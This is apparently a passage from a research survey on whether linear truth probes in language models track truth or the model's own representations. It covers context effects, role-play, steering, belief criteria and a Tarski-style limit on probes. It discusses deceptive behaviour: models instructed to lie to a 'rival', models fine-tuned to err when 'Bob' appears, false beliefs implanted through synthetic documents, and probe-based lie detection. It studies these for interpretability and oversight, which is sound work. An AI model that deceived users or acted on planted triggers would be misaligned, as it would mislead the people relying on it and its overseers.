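Schouten and colleagues used two error measures to test whether the probe's scores followed the model's own view of a premise or the prompt's claim about it. Both are expressed as multiples of the original premise's effect. If the model relied on its own view, calling the premise correct or incorrect should make no difference, and the probe's error by that standard was 1.16. If the model accepted the prompt's claim, denying a supporting premise should never raise the answer's score above its score with no premise, and the error by that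 standard was 0.08. The probe's scores therefore followed what the prompt asserted, which favours the representation reading.

A defender of the truth reading can answer that the context changed what the sentence means. After a prompt denies that New York is in the northern hemisphere, perhaps the question is about an imaginary New York, where June could be the right answer. Something like this has to be true in another of Schouten and colleagues' datasets, where the prompt describes a picture, such as four children playing in some water, and the probe scores a statement such as "The children are wet." The model has no picture, so only the description can make the statement true or false.

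But the probe didn't score the pictures very sensibly either. Statements that followed from the description averaged 0.90. When the prompt called the description incorrect, nothing supported these statements any more, so their average should have dropped to about 0.51, the average for statements without a description. It dropped only to 0.81.

Irrelevant text is a problem for both readings. On the science questions, the score of a probe trained without premises changed about as much when random characters came before the answer as when the real premise did. Training with premises roughly halved this effect. Random characters don't change any fact, and they shouldn't change what the model represents about the answer. A defender of the representation reading could reply that they do change it, but checking this would require a separate measure of what the model represents. Until we have one,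 the simpler explanation is that the score partly tracks a proxy for truth or for the model's representation.

Schouten and colleagues also changed the activations in Llama-2-13B without changing the text. They shifted a premise's activations towards the false end of the probe's direction and then measured the score of the answer that followed. Scores fell by at most about ten percentage points for answers that the premise supported, and rose for answers that it contradicted. I think this is better evidence for the representation reading than the premise results, because the wording stayed the same, so it could not have changed the subject.

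 A defender of the truth reading can still reply that the effect is small, and that interfering with any instrument changes its readings.

### How context rotates the truth direction

A probe fitted on bare statements has a fixed direction, but the direction that best separates true from false may change when other text is added to the prompt. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, measured this change in four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. Their prompts instructed the model to write a completion that supported or refuted a statement. For each statement, they subtracted the activation just before a false completion from the activation just before a true one, and called the result a truth vector. They then measured the angle θ between the vectors with and without context, and the ratio r of their lengths.

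If a fixed probe's direction is the truth vector without context, adding context multiplies the gap between its scores for true and false statements (before the sigmoid) by r cos θ. With r = 1.2 and θ = 60°, the gap shrinks to 0.6 times its original size, even though the truth vector has become longer. If θ is above 90°, the probe scores false statements higher than true ones.

The angle was close to 90° in early layers. It was smallest near layer 15 in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Nemo-12B, and between layers 20 and 25 in the two smaller models. It never reached zero, and in later layers it stayed level or grew again.

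Context that contradicted what the model had learned generally rotated the vector more than context that agreed with it. In Llama's final layer, contradicting context rotated it by 22° more than random characters of the same length did, while agreeing context differed from random characters by only 2°. Adarsh and colleagues conclude that conflict produces larger geometric changes, but this conclusion holds for the vector's direction more than for its length. In three of the four models, agreeing context lengthened the vector more than contradicting context did (by 34% against 20% in Llama).

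The extra rotation suggests that the model's stored knowledge and the prompt compete, which fits the representation reading. A defender of the truth reading could respond by fitting probes in the middle layers, where the angle is smallest. The vectors may also reflect, in part, that the model is about to write something false, because the prompt tells it which completion to write.

### The correct answer and the required answer

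In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 3 27B questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", each followed by "Yes" or "No", and trained a probe on the activation over the answer. With nothing else in the prompt, the probe separated right from wrong answers cleanly. They then added a short conversation in which the user said it was opposite day and the model gave a few reversed answers. After that conversation, the probe scored the wrong answers higher than the right ones.

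Lampinen and colleagues suspected that their probe had learned which answer the situation called for. In ordinary prompts, that is the correct one. Jayabahu calls this complete agreement between labels "perfect aliasing", and the game with the secret bit, where the model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite, shows how it works:

| Trial | True bit | Required answer | Score if the probe follows the true bit | Score if it follows the required answer |
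|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ally, bit is 0 | 0 | 0 | low | low |
| Ally, bit is 1 | 1 | 1 | high | high |
| Rival, bit is 0 | 0 | 1 | low | high |
| Rival, bit is 1 | 1 | 0 | high | low |

The two labels match in the ally rows, so a probe fitted on them could be following either one, and testing it on more ally trials can't show which. In the rival rows, a probe that follows the required answer ranks "bit is 0" above "bit is 1", which could explain the AUC close to 0.

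Adding the rival rows to the training set, labelled with the true bit, gives four rows with labels 0, 1, 0, 1 and required answers 0, 1, 1, 0. A probe that fits all four can't be using the required answer alone, or a weighted sum of the required answer and the listener's role. Let a be the required answer and r the role, with 0 for an ally and 1 for a rival, and suppose the score before the sigmoid is αa + βr + b. The two rows where the true bit is 1 score α + b and β + b, and the two where it is 0 score b and α + β + b. Each pair sums to α + β + 2b, so the first two scores can't both be higher than the last two, as fitting the labels would require.

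Jayabahu's results don't quite complete this argument. Probes fitted on both kinds of trial had an AUC of 1.000, but only on rival trials, where an ally-fitted probe with its sign reversed would do nearly as well. Jayabahu did not keep the matching figures for held-out ally trials. However, in four trained models, the directions of the ally-fitted probe and the probe fitted on both kinds of trial had a cosine of 0.53 to 0.59, whereas a reversed probe would have a cosine of −1 with the original.

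The same table shows why this experiment can't distinguish truth from representation. The prompt states the bit, so the model presumably represents it correctly on every row, and a column for "bit as the model represents it" would be identical to the column for the true bit. Jayabahu also tried a version in which the model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities. In Qwen2.5-14B, the probe's AUC on rival trials was 1.000 from layer 32 onwards, although the model answered only 86% of ally trials correctly. The probe did better than the model's replies, which fits the truth reading. It also fits the representation reading, because the model may have worked out the bit correctly and then given the wrong reply.

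Probes fitted on ally trials can also vary unpredictably in how well they perform on rival trials. Jayabahu tested 14 versions of the instruction to deceive rivals on Llama-3.1-8B. Probes refitted for each version had AUCs for the true bit ranging from 0.080 to 1.000 on rival trials, while a single frozen probe stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. For one version, both probes were perfect on held-out ally trials, but on the same rival trials the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe scored 0.986. Someone who looked only at the refitted probes might have concluded that the prompt's wording reversed the model's representation of truth.

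Aliasing makes inversion possible but not inevitable. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Linear probes, particularly in middle layers, usually followed the correct answer instead of the model's output. The best method recovered 89% of the difference in AUC between truthful and untruthful prompts, and 75% on questions harder than those in its training set. Jayabahu's ally-fitted probes also ranked the true bit perfectly in earlier layers but inverted in later ones. These results count against the idea that probes only read out the answer the model is about to give. They don't favour the view that probes read out truth over the view that they read out what the model represents, since a model that learns to give wrong answers after "Bob"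 may still represent the right ones.

### Role-play

After the opposite-day result, Lampinen and colleagues trained a new probe on data that included opposite-day prompts, so it had to rank correct answers higher whether or not the prompt reversed the model's behaviour. They then replayed two conversations to Gemma, one in which a model discusses its own consciousness and one in which a model talks about the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god.

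The probe's scores on general science questions stayed roughly the same throughout, but its scores on questions about the conversation's topic reversed, so that factually wrong answers scored higher than correct ones. This happened even though another model had produced the conversations. Gemma's own conversation about consciousness had a similar effect. When the script had two models argue for and against being conscious, the scores swung back and forth. A science fiction story clearly framed as a story had a much weaker effect.

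This seems to support the representation reading if "you" in "Do you experience qualia?" still means Gemma, because no fact about Gemma changed during the conversation. But if the conversation has introduced a conscious character, the question may now be about that character, and "Yes" may be true of it. The chakra conversation was meant to be less ambiguous, but it also has a fictional speaker. The steady scores on science questions don't favor either reading, because a conversation about chakras changes neither whether sound travels through space nor the model's reasons for thinking that it doesn't.

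Sturgeon and colleagues avoided the problem of "you" by testing statements about the world. They had Llama 3.3 70B play 15 historical characters, some real people and some general types from a period. The test statements included the period falsehoods mentioned earlier, such as the one about the luminiferous aether. They scaled the scores so that ordinary false statements average 0 and ordinary true ones average 1.

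With only a system prompt, the model adopted the character's identity in every check. But even after fine-tuning on 300 questions answered in character, the period falsehoods rose by only 0.05, to 0.43, compared with 0.86 for truths the character would have accepted. When a user challenged the fine-tuned models, they defended only 14% of the period falsehoods, often retracting the claim while staying in character.

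Both readings can explain these results if the model still represented the claims as false. The results do count against the view that the score tracks what the model is about to say. Oddly, though, the period falsehoods started well above ordinary falsehoods, at about 0.38 if a rise of 0.05 brought them to 0.43. The model may be less sure that the period claims are false, or the probe may respond to how plausible a claim sounds or how widely people once accepted it.

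The conversations may have had a large effect and the historical characters a small one because of their subject matter. Lampinen and colleagues found reversals on questions about the conversation itself, while a model has plenty of other evidence about the aether. The statement's position is probably not the reason, because Sturgeon and colleagues got similar results when they moved it from the user's turn to the model's.

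### Training a model on falsehoods

Sturgeon and colleagues found a larger shift after training that had nothing to do with history. Fine-tuning a model on narrowly harmful material, such as bad medical advice, can make it behave badly on unrelated topics, an effect known as emergent misalignment. In Llama 3.3 70B, scores rose by 0.28 on the same scale for false statements that denied historical atrocities or endorsed the people responsible, and hardly changed for neutral statements. The training did not change whether the statements were true, so the representation reading explains the rise more easily.

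This evidence has weak points. A rise of 0.28 covers only about a quarter of the distance between ordinary false and true statements, and a statement that endorses a dictator expresses an attitude as well as a claim. The behavioural tests are also hard to interpret. The model defended 56% of the false statements when challenged, but only 35% of the true ones it had asserted, so defending a claim can't be a simple measure of how strongly the model represents it as true. A more elaborate form of character training led the model to defend 62% of its character's false beliefs, while the scores for those beliefs rose by only 0.12.

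Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted specific false claims in Llama 3.3 70B. One was that people usually bake cakes at 450 °F (the usual temperature is 350 °F). For each claim, they generated 40,000 documents that treated it as true, including news articles and textbooks, and fine-tuned the model on these and 40,000 ordinary web pages. For comparison, they wrote persuasive system prompts that asserted the same claims.

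Models given the prompt used the false claim when they wrote code for a smart oven or estimated a bakery's costs. But they often abandoned it in a debate, and probes could distinguish the activations it produced from those produced by genuine facts. Models trained on the documents usually defended the claim, and it produced activations much like those of a genuine fact. The training worked less well for claims that contradict basic science, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. The models' belief in these claims was fragile, and the activations remained distinguishable from those of real knowledge.

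This is the comparison needed in the Great Wall example, between a model that represents a false claim as false and one that has learned to represent it as true. The claim is false in both cases, but its activations look true only in the second model, as the representation reading predicts. A defender of the truth reading can say that Slocum and colleagues broke the link between the facts and the training text, and that an instrument given false inputs will give false readings. That is a fair defence of the probe as a fallible guide to truth, but anyone who makes it accepts that the probe's output depends on what the model has learned.

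Likelihood is a more serious alternative explanation, because 40,000 documents about baking at 450 °F must also make the claim more probable as text. The prompting results are some evidence against this explanation. A prompt that asserts the claim should also make it more probable, but it did not make the activations look like those of a genuine fact.

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes a method that could improve this test. It fine-tunes a model once, on documents about many false facts, each of which begins by stating its fact. This is meant to make the model treat any new false fact in its prompt as if it had learned it in training. The method comes close to training on each fact separately on some evaluations but falls short on others. If it works well enough, researchers could give the model the same prompt and false statement before and after this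 training. Any difference between the probe's two scores could not come from the facts or the wording, though the training might also have changed the likelihood the model assigns to the statement.

### When the probe and the model's answer disagree

A probe sometimes labels a claim correctly when the model's own answer is wrong. *Cognitive Dissonance* (2023) is an early argument against concluding too quickly that the model is lying in such cases. One of its examples is a model that gives a high probability to "yes" when asked whether the musician Sting is a police officer.

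Both the model's answer and the probe's score are probabilities. If the model gives "yes" 0.55 and the probe gives it 0.45, they disagree, but both are close to undecided. Something like deception would require the two to disagree confidently. *Cognitive Dissonance* found that most mismatches occurred when the probe or the model's answer was uncertain. A probe can also be more accurate than the model's answer simply because its decision boundary was fitted to labelled examples, while the model's answer had no such correction. Disagreement of this kind doesn't help settle whether the probe reads out truth or what the model represents.

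Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, trained a probe to predict whether a model's first answers to trivia questions were correct, froze it, and tracked its score as the conversation continued. The user then either asked the question again, agreed with the answer, argued for a wrong answer or supplied the right one. When Qwen2.5-7B kept a wrong answer after the user asked again, the score rose by an average of 0.32 on questions the probe had not seen in training. The answer was still wrong, so the idea that the probe reads out truth can't explain the rise.

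Two of Tran's other results fit the truth reading. The score rose when the model switched to the right answer and fell when the user talked the model out of a right answer. But the wrong answers that the model kept are a problem for the representation reading too. Tran also asked the model whether its answer was true and recorded the probability it gave to "true". On those wrong answers, this probability rose by only 0.012. If it is a fair measure of the model's view, the probe score rose without the view changing. Tran concludes that the score follows the answer the model keeps. A defender of the representation reading could reply that the model's report about its own answer may be less reliable than the probe score.

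Some of the rise could also come from the longer conversation raising all the scores, much as a chat format did in Sturgeon and colleagues' tests. Wrong answers start lower, so they have more room to rise. But a uniform shift would leave the ranking unchanged, and the probe's AUC for correctness fell from 0.85 to 0.65 when the user argued for wrong answers. The AUC of the model's own judgement stayed at about 0.86.

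The result may not generalize across models. On unseen questions, Llama-3-8B also gave higher scores to wrong answers that it kept. But the effect did not hold up in four other models, and the scores fell in Mistral-7B and Phi-4.

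## Standards for saying that a model represents a sentence as true

The results in the previous section count against the truth reading, but they don't establish the representation reading. A probe can find a pattern that separates its training labels even if the model never uses that pattern.

*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a philosophical overview, describes the probe that Bürger and colleagues used to separate clear lies from clear truths with 94% accuracy. It concludes from such probes that the model determines whether a statement is true in its early to middle layers. But the accuracy shows only that a classifier can find this information in the model.

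*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) describes a case where a model seems not to use what a probe finds. A probe on the language model Minerva-7B distinguished true premises from false ones with 77% accuracy. The experiment used 25 prompts on which the model gave a false answer although its activations contained the true one. Removing the probe's direction from the activations restored the true answer on none of these prompts. Removing a different direction, tied to the token for the false answer, restored it on 11.

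*Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) reports a similar gap outside the study of truth. The model OLMo-2-1B read sequences produced by a process with hidden states, and a probe recovered the correct probabilities of those states from its activations. But even replacing the whole activation failed to change the model's predictions to match. Jayabahu makes the same reservation about the probes that recovered the secret bit perfectly. In two of the set-ups, small pushes along the probe's direction had no effect on whether the model told rivals the truth. (In one of these, the model never told them the truth to begin with, so the test could only have detected an increase.)

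### Four criteria

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for deciding when a representation is enough like a belief to be called one. They are looking for a mechanism by which the model tags a sentence as true or false and then uses the tag, along with other information, to produce its output. Meeting each criterion is a matter of degree. The examples below use made-up scores.

| Criterion | Pass | Fail |
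|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The probe classifies 95 of 100 well-known facts and falsehoods correctly. | It classifies only 50 of them correctly. |
| Coherence | "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "The dog is to the left of the cup" both score 0.9. | The first scores 0.9 and the second 0.3. |
| Uniformity | A direction fitted on cities also ranks true sums above false ones. | The same direction ranks false sums above true ones. |
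| Use | Pushing "Umbrellas help keep people dry" towards the false end makes the model recommend a newspaper for a walk in the rain. | The model recommends the umbrella however far one pushes. |

Accuracy is used here as evidence about what the model represents, not as a sign that the probe reads out truth. If a model has beliefs, true ones should help to explain why it performs well, so a representation that is mostly wrong about simple facts is a poor candidate for belief. Someone interpreting an unknown language has to start in the same way, by assuming that its speakers are right about obvious things such as whether it is raining. Herrmann and Levinstein considered asking only that the representation be reasonable given the model's training text. That would be fairer to a model trained on falsehoods, but reasonableness is much harder to test. Accuracy can be tested only on sentences whose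 truth is settled, which excludes "Humans have free will". A probe can also be accurate on its own dataset for the wrong reason, as the failures on negated sentences showed.

For coherence, suppose that the scores are probabilities. A sentence and its negation must then have scores that add up to 1. If "Paris is in France" scores a and "Proust was a French author" scores b, the score for both together must satisfy

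max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ score of "A and B" ≤ min(a, b)

If a probe scores one claim at 0.9 and another at 0.8, the sentence joining them with "and" has to score between 0.7 and 0.8. A score of 0.95 would be incoherent, since two claims can't be more probable together than either is alone. This test needs no labels, so it works even for sentences whose truth nobody knows. For example, nobody knows whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, but the scores for "even" and "odd" should still add up to 1.

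Coherence alone is too weak a standard, because a probe that tracked what is true in some other possible world would be perfectly coherent but wrong about ours. Passing a coherence test is also weaker evidence when the training method rewards coherence, as CCS does.

Uniformity requires one decoding method to work across topics. A direction that points toward true sentences on one topic and false sentences on another would fail. Herrmann and Levinstein call this requirement pragmatic, since a model could track truth in a piecemeal way that no simple probe could follow. They would accept a more complicated method if it worked generally. Poulis and colleagues found that harder statements become decodable only in later layers, which is compatible with uniformity only if researchers can predict which layer to read. Using the labels to choose the best layer for each topic wouldn't help with sentences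 whose truth value is unknown.

Use is the hardest criterion to test. With grammar, the expected effect is clear. If one edits the representation of "People" from plural to singular, the model should continue with "is" instead of "are". The effect of a belief depends on other factors, such as the model's aim. A model that aims to inform and one that aims to deceive would both do better with true beliefs, but they would write opposite things.

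A representation has to meet all four criteria at once, and the best candidate for one may not be the best for another. The general truth direction that Ying and colleagues found is the stronger candidate for uniformity, but their more specific directions are stronger candidates for use, because pushing along them changed the model's behaviour more.

### Testing the criteria together

In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) applied all four criteria to decoder-only models, which process text from left to right. They fitted linear probes to the activations that pass between layers and to the outputs of single attention heads, which move information from earlier tokens to later ones.

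Large models did well on accuracy, because their activations strongly distinguished true statements from false ones. They also did well on use, because pushing activations along the probes' directions reliably changed the models' behaviour. Coherence was only moderate across the models. On uniformity, probes trained on diverse data found consistent directions across domains. The results were most encouraging for single attention heads. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that language models can have beliefs under some standard accounts of belief, such as minimal functionalism, which defines a mental state by the role it plays.

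The moderate result for coherence matters most for the representation reading. A representation of what a sentence claims should stay the same when the wording changes, so a lack of coherence suggests that the probe partly reads the wording. On uniformity, the probes may just have added together several topic-specific directions, as a probe trained on diverse data can.

### Pushing the model from false to true

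The best-known evidence for use comes from Marks and Tegmark, who first had to find which activations to change. They gave LLaMA-2-13B a prompt with two labelled statements about cities, followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". They then ran the model on a true version, with Toronto in place of Chicago, and saved the activations. They copied these into the model's run on the false version one at a time, for each token and layer, and measured how far each change shifted the model's answer from FALSE towards TRUE.

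The copying had a large effect in three places: over the name of the city, over the last word of the statement and its full stop, and over the last token of the prompt, where the model is about to give its answer. Marks and Tegmark suspected that the activations at the end of the statement represented the statement as true or false, so they shifted those.

They fitted the direction on one topic and tested it on another. For example, they computed the difference-in-means direction from sentences about cities and their negations, then added it to the activations at the end of false statements about Spanish words and subtracted it for true ones. They scaled the direction so that adding it once would turn the average false training statement into the average true one, as measured by the probe. In the prompt, they again gave two labelled examples and asked whether a third statement was TRUE or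 FALSE.

They measured the result as a share of the gap between the model's answers to false and true statements:

effect = (D_shifted − D_false) / (D_true − D_false)

Here D is the average of P(TRUE) − P(FALSE), taken over the false statements, the true statements, or the false statements after the shift. An effect of 0 means the shift left D unchanged, and an effect of 1 means the model called false statements TRUE as confidently, on average, as it did true ones. If D is −0.8 for false statements and 0.8 for true ones, an effect of 0.85 would raise D for the false statements to −0.8 + 0.85 × 1.6 = 0.56, so the model would favour TRUE on average. The measure for true statements works the same way in reverse.

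| Training sentences and method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and negations, difference in means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Cities and negations, logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| "Larger" and "smaller", difference in means | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Likely and unlikely text, difference in means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

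*MURANO* (2026), which introduces software for such experiments, reproduced the first result for the 13B model, with effects of 0.88 and 0.98.

The intervention changes the model's answer without changing what any Spanish word means, so the answer depends on something in the activations that can be wrong. This fits the representation reading. Unlike accuracy, the intervention also shows that the model's output responds to the direction the probe found. The two methods in the first two rows were about equally accurate at classifying the Spanish statements, but in the 13B model the difference-in-means direction had about twice the effect or more.

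The last row is a reason not to conclude that the direction stands for truth. Marks and Tegmark trained that row's probe on likelihood instead of truth, yet adding its direction still moved the 13B model 70% of the way from FALSE to TRUE. They suggest this may be because truth and likelihood are so strongly correlated in the Spanish statements. Repeating the test on negated Spanish statements, where the two usually conflict, would help because a truth direction should still push the model towards TRUE, while the effect of a likelihood direction should weaken or reverse.

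The experiment also measured only the choice between TRUE and FALSE, so any direction that made the model more inclined to answer TRUE would have passed. Marks and Tegmark fitted their directions on sentences with no question attached, which makes it less likely that the directions only encourage the answer TRUE. The test would be more convincing if intervening on the directions changed behaviour that the prompt had not asked for.

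### Whether a model takes back its answer

Yang and Jia (2025) ran a test of this kind in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* They collected wrong answers that a model had given but could recognise as wrong. For example, a model asked to name a politician born in New York City might answer "Hillary Clinton", yet give a different birthplace when asked where she was born. Yang and Jia then let the model continue writing after its answer to see whether it would retract it. On questions of this type, Llama-3.1-8B retracted only about 26% of its wrong answers, Olmo2-7B 13% and Qwen2.5-7B 11%.

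Yang and Jia trained probes to separate correct from incorrect answers to ordinary trivia and science questions. On new answers, the probes were poor at predicting which were correct but much better at predicting which the model would retract. So although the probes were trained on correctness, their scores tracked something closer to the model's own judgement at that moment.

They then pushed the activation over the last token of the answer along a difference-in-means direction computed from the same trivia and science questions. Pushing it towards "incorrect" made the models retract more than 70% of all answers, including correct ones, and pushing it towards "correct" brought retractions down to almost zero. Yang and Jia had chosen the strength of the push by hand so that it would work, so the size of the effect is weaker evidence than the fact that it went in both directions. Part of the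 effect came from changing how soon the model stopped after its answer. Still, the model had not been asked to assess its answer, and it often went on to write facts that could be used to check the answer, such as the person's birthplace. These results come close to meeting the use criterion.

Other interventions have worked less evenly. Ying and colleagues found that pushing along a truth direction had a large effect on questions where the model was already confident of the right answer, but little effect where it preferred the wrong one. They conclude that the push strengthens knowledge the model already has rather than correcting its wrong answers.

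An intervention that has no effect is hard to interpret. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) reports a direction related to whether a causal claim agrees with common sense. Erasing it disrupted the model's internal comparison of paired prompts, but pushing along it didn't reliably flip the model's yes-or-no answer. Replacing the whole activation with one from a matching prompt flipped 57% of the answers, so the direction may have been only part of what the model used. The method can also fail. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026), a push changed none of 400 answers, even at the position where the researchers had expected it to work, so they drew no conclusion about whether the model used the information.

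### Whether to call it belief

Levinstein and Herrmann hold that whether language models have beliefs is an empirical question, and that the fact that training rewards prediction can't settle it in advance. The four criteria are a way of investigating it. If no representation in a model meets them, Herrmann and Levinstein think talk of the model's beliefs would not be very useful. They look inside the model because the usual ways of finding out what people believe don't carry over. An economist can pay people for forecasts using a formula that earns them the most when they answer honestly, but a language model can't receive the money and may not care about it.

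Some researchers judge what a model believes by its behaviour. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) attributes a belief to a model if the model consistently states it when asked directly, and measures accuracy and coherence from the answers alone. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) treats a belief as a hidden quantity that any one output may reflect only roughly. It draws on the philosophical view that a system has whatever beliefs and desires predict its actions well enough. On that view, a probe's output can be evidence of a belief, but a wider pattern of behaviour could outweigh it.

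Chalmers argues in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that researchers should interpret AI systems in terms of propositional attitudes, such as believing, wanting or supposing that something is the case. The attitude matters as well as the content, because a system that represents a war as having begun is very different from one whose goal is to start a war. His long-term aim is "thought logging", a running record of a system's attitudes. For a chess program, the record might list the goal of winning and a probability of 0.8 that a certain queen move will achieve it.

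Chalmers groups theories of what a state represents around two ideas, the information the state carries and how the system uses it. Probing relies on information, and interventions can add evidence about use. In one of his examples, researchers changed an activation in a network trained on the board game Othello so that it represented a white piece on a square instead of a black one. The network then chose moves that suited the changed board.

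Chalmers's distinction between dispositional beliefs and occurrent judgements explains the Hillary Clinton example. A person has dispositional beliefs even while asleep, whereas an occurrent judgement is active at the moment. Chalmers places a neural network's dispositional beliefs in its weights and its occurrent judgements in its activations. A model could therefore store the right birthplace in its weights while its activations mark the wrong answer as correct. A truth probe takes only activations as input, so at best it reads the occurrent judgement.

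Chalmers replies that researchers can set aside the word "belief" when critics object that a language model can't have beliefs without consciousness, understanding or a mind. We can say that a thermostat represents the current temperature and has a target temperature without deciding whether it has a mind. We can likewise say that a model represents a sentence as true without settling that question.

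Changing the word doesn't answer every version of the objection. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, point out that a model might accept a claim without believing it. A lawyer, for example, may accept during a trial that her client is innocent while privately thinking he is guilty. Accepted claims can guide behaviour, fit together and cover many subjects, so they could meet much the same criteria as beliefs. But beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same across contexts, while acceptance changes with what is practically at stake. Friedman and Duede argue that probes are too coarse to tell the two apart, and that researchers need to study behaviour in many contexts. The context effects in the previous section could be a sign of acceptance, though a model whose view changed with the prompt would produce similar scores.

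### Detecting lies and checking facts

The choice between the two readings matters in practice because a lie detector should flag claims that the model represents as false, while a fact checker should flag false claims however the model represents them.

| The model represents its claim as | The claim is | A lie detector should | A fact checker should |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | pass it | pass it |
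| true | false | pass it | flag it |
| false | true | flag it | pass it |
| false | false | flag it | flag it |

Suppose a shop's chatbot has a schedule in its prompt that shows a parcel leaving the warehouse on Thursday. On Tuesday, a customer complains, and the chatbot writes, "Your parcel left this morning." A probe that reads the model's representation gives this sentence a score of 0.04, and the shop investigates. It finds that a warehouse worker had sent the parcel early without updating the schedule, so the sentence was true. A perfect truth probe would not have flagged the sentence, but the low score was still correct for this probe, because the chatbot represented the sentence as false and wrote it anyway.

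A low score isn't enough to show that a model lied. The model might be writing fiction or quoting someone else, and *Cognitive Dissonance* showed that a probe and a model's answer often disagree only because one of them is uncertain. If a probe reads what the model accepts for the purposes of the conversation, rather than what it believes, a chatbot that has accepted its sales pitch could get a high score for a claim that it would represent as false elsewhere. If the model's activations mark the Hillary Clinton answer as correct while the model writes it, the answer is a mistake, not a lie, and a lie detector shouldn't flag it even though the model can give the right birthplace when asked.

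Now suppose an editor uses a similar probe to check facts. A model has drafted 200 claims for a reference book, 180 true and 20 false. It represents all the true claims as true. It also represents 15 of the false ones as true, because it learned those errors from its training text, and represents the other 5 as false. A perfect representation probe flags those 5 and passes the remaining 195. The share of true claims rises only from 90% to 180/195, or about 92%, and each of the 15 remaining errors has a high score that seems to confirm it.

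A better probe on the same model wouldn't help the editor, since this one already reads the model's representation perfectly. Probing a second model might catch some of the 15 errors, but not the misconceptions that both models learned from similar text. The editor has to check the claims against a source outside the models to catch those.

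## What the liar argument proves about truth probes

No probe can be right about every sentence if those sentences include ones about the probe itself. We can prove this without an experiment by adapting a theorem that the logician Alfred Tarski published in 1933, which formalizes the liar sentence. Despite its name, the liar has little to do with lie detection, since the puzzle seems to be about truth and doesn't depend on anyone's intentions, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Liar Paradox* entry notes. The proof rules out only perfect accuracy, and this limit applies to people as well as probes.

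### Tarski's theorem

The language of arithmetic has symbols for whole numbers, addition, multiplication and the usual logical words. If we give each formula a code number, a formula about numbers can also describe formulas. For example, one formula is true of exactly the code numbers of sentences containing "not". Tarski's theorem is that no formula of arithmetic is true of exactly the code numbers of true sentences of arithmetic.

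The proof needs a sentence that refers to itself, but arithmetic has no word for "this". Yanofsky's *A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points* gives an English example from the philosopher W. V. Quine that also avoids the word. It is roughly: "is false when placed after its own quotation" is false when placed after its own quotation. The sentence describes the result of placing the quoted phrase after its own quotation. That result is the sentence itself, so the sentence refers to itself.

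The same procedure works in arithmetic, because a calculation can turn a formula's code into the code of that formula applied to its own code. This leads to the diagonal lemma: for any property that arithmetic can express, there is a sentence that is true if and only if its own code has that property.

Now suppose that some formula True(x) did pick out the true sentences. Every sentence S would then satisfy

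S ↔ True(S)

where ↔ means "if and only if". Applying the diagonal lemma to the property "not True" gives a sentence L for which

L ↔ not True(L)

The first line also holds for L, so True(L) ↔ not True(L), which is a contradiction. No such formula exists.

A richer language, such as that of set theory, can define truth for arithmetic without contradicting the theorem, but it can't define truth for its own sentences.

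### From formulas to probes

Jansma puts a truth probe in place of the formula True(x). English can name the probe, so we can write a diagonal sentence D: "This probe scores this sentence as false." Suppose a score of 0.5 or more counts as true and a lower score as false. D is true if and only if the probe scores it as false. If the probe were right about every sentence, it would also score D as true if and only if D were true. It would therefore score D as true if and only if it scored D as false, which is impossible.

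The contradiction comes from assuming that the probe is always right. Without that assumption, D is an ordinary claim about a program's output, which anyone can check by running the program. The table also includes a mirror sentence, M, which says that the probe scores M as true.

| Score | D: "This probe scores this sentence as false" | Probe's verdict on D | M: "This probe scores this sentence as true" | Probe's verdict on M |
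|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | true | wrong | false | right |
| 0.74 | false | wrong | true | right |

If the probe gives D a score of 0.31, it classifies D as false. That is what D says, so D is true. If the score is 0.74, the probe classifies D as true, so D is false. D has a definite truth value in both cases, and the probe gets it wrong each time.

Unlike D, the plain liar, "This sentence is false," doesn't mention a probe, so running one doesn't settle its truth value. The sentence can't consistently be called either true or false. Because it has no correct answer, a score of 0.31 on it can't be a mistake in the way that 0.31 on D is. Showing that a probe makes an error therefore requires D.

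D is paradoxical only if we assume that the probe never errs, though Jansma presents it as a paradox. Yanofsky argues that all such arguments reveal limitations, not paradoxes. One of his examples is a village barber who shaves exactly those villagers who don't shave themselves. This barber would shave himself if and only if he didn't. The solution is that there is no such village, and likewise there is no probe that is right about every sentence.

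The probe is right about the mirror sentence, M, whatever it outputs. Like the truth-teller, "This sentence is true," M can consistently be either true or false, but in M's case the probe's score determines which.

This makes D and M useless for measuring how good a probe is. Every probe, even one with random weights, would have 0% accuracy on 100 differently worded versions of D and 100% accuracy on 100 versions of M. AUC has the same problem. If any probe scored some versions of D below 0.5 and others above, the low-scoring ones would all be true and the high-scoring ones all false, so its AUC would be exactly 0. For M, it would be exactly 1.

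The proof doesn't require the model to understand D or to have any information about the probe. D is about this probe because the people using the sentence mean it that way. The proof also doesn't depend on the erratic scores that Jansma's small probe gave to diagonal sentences, since any other scores would have been wrong too.

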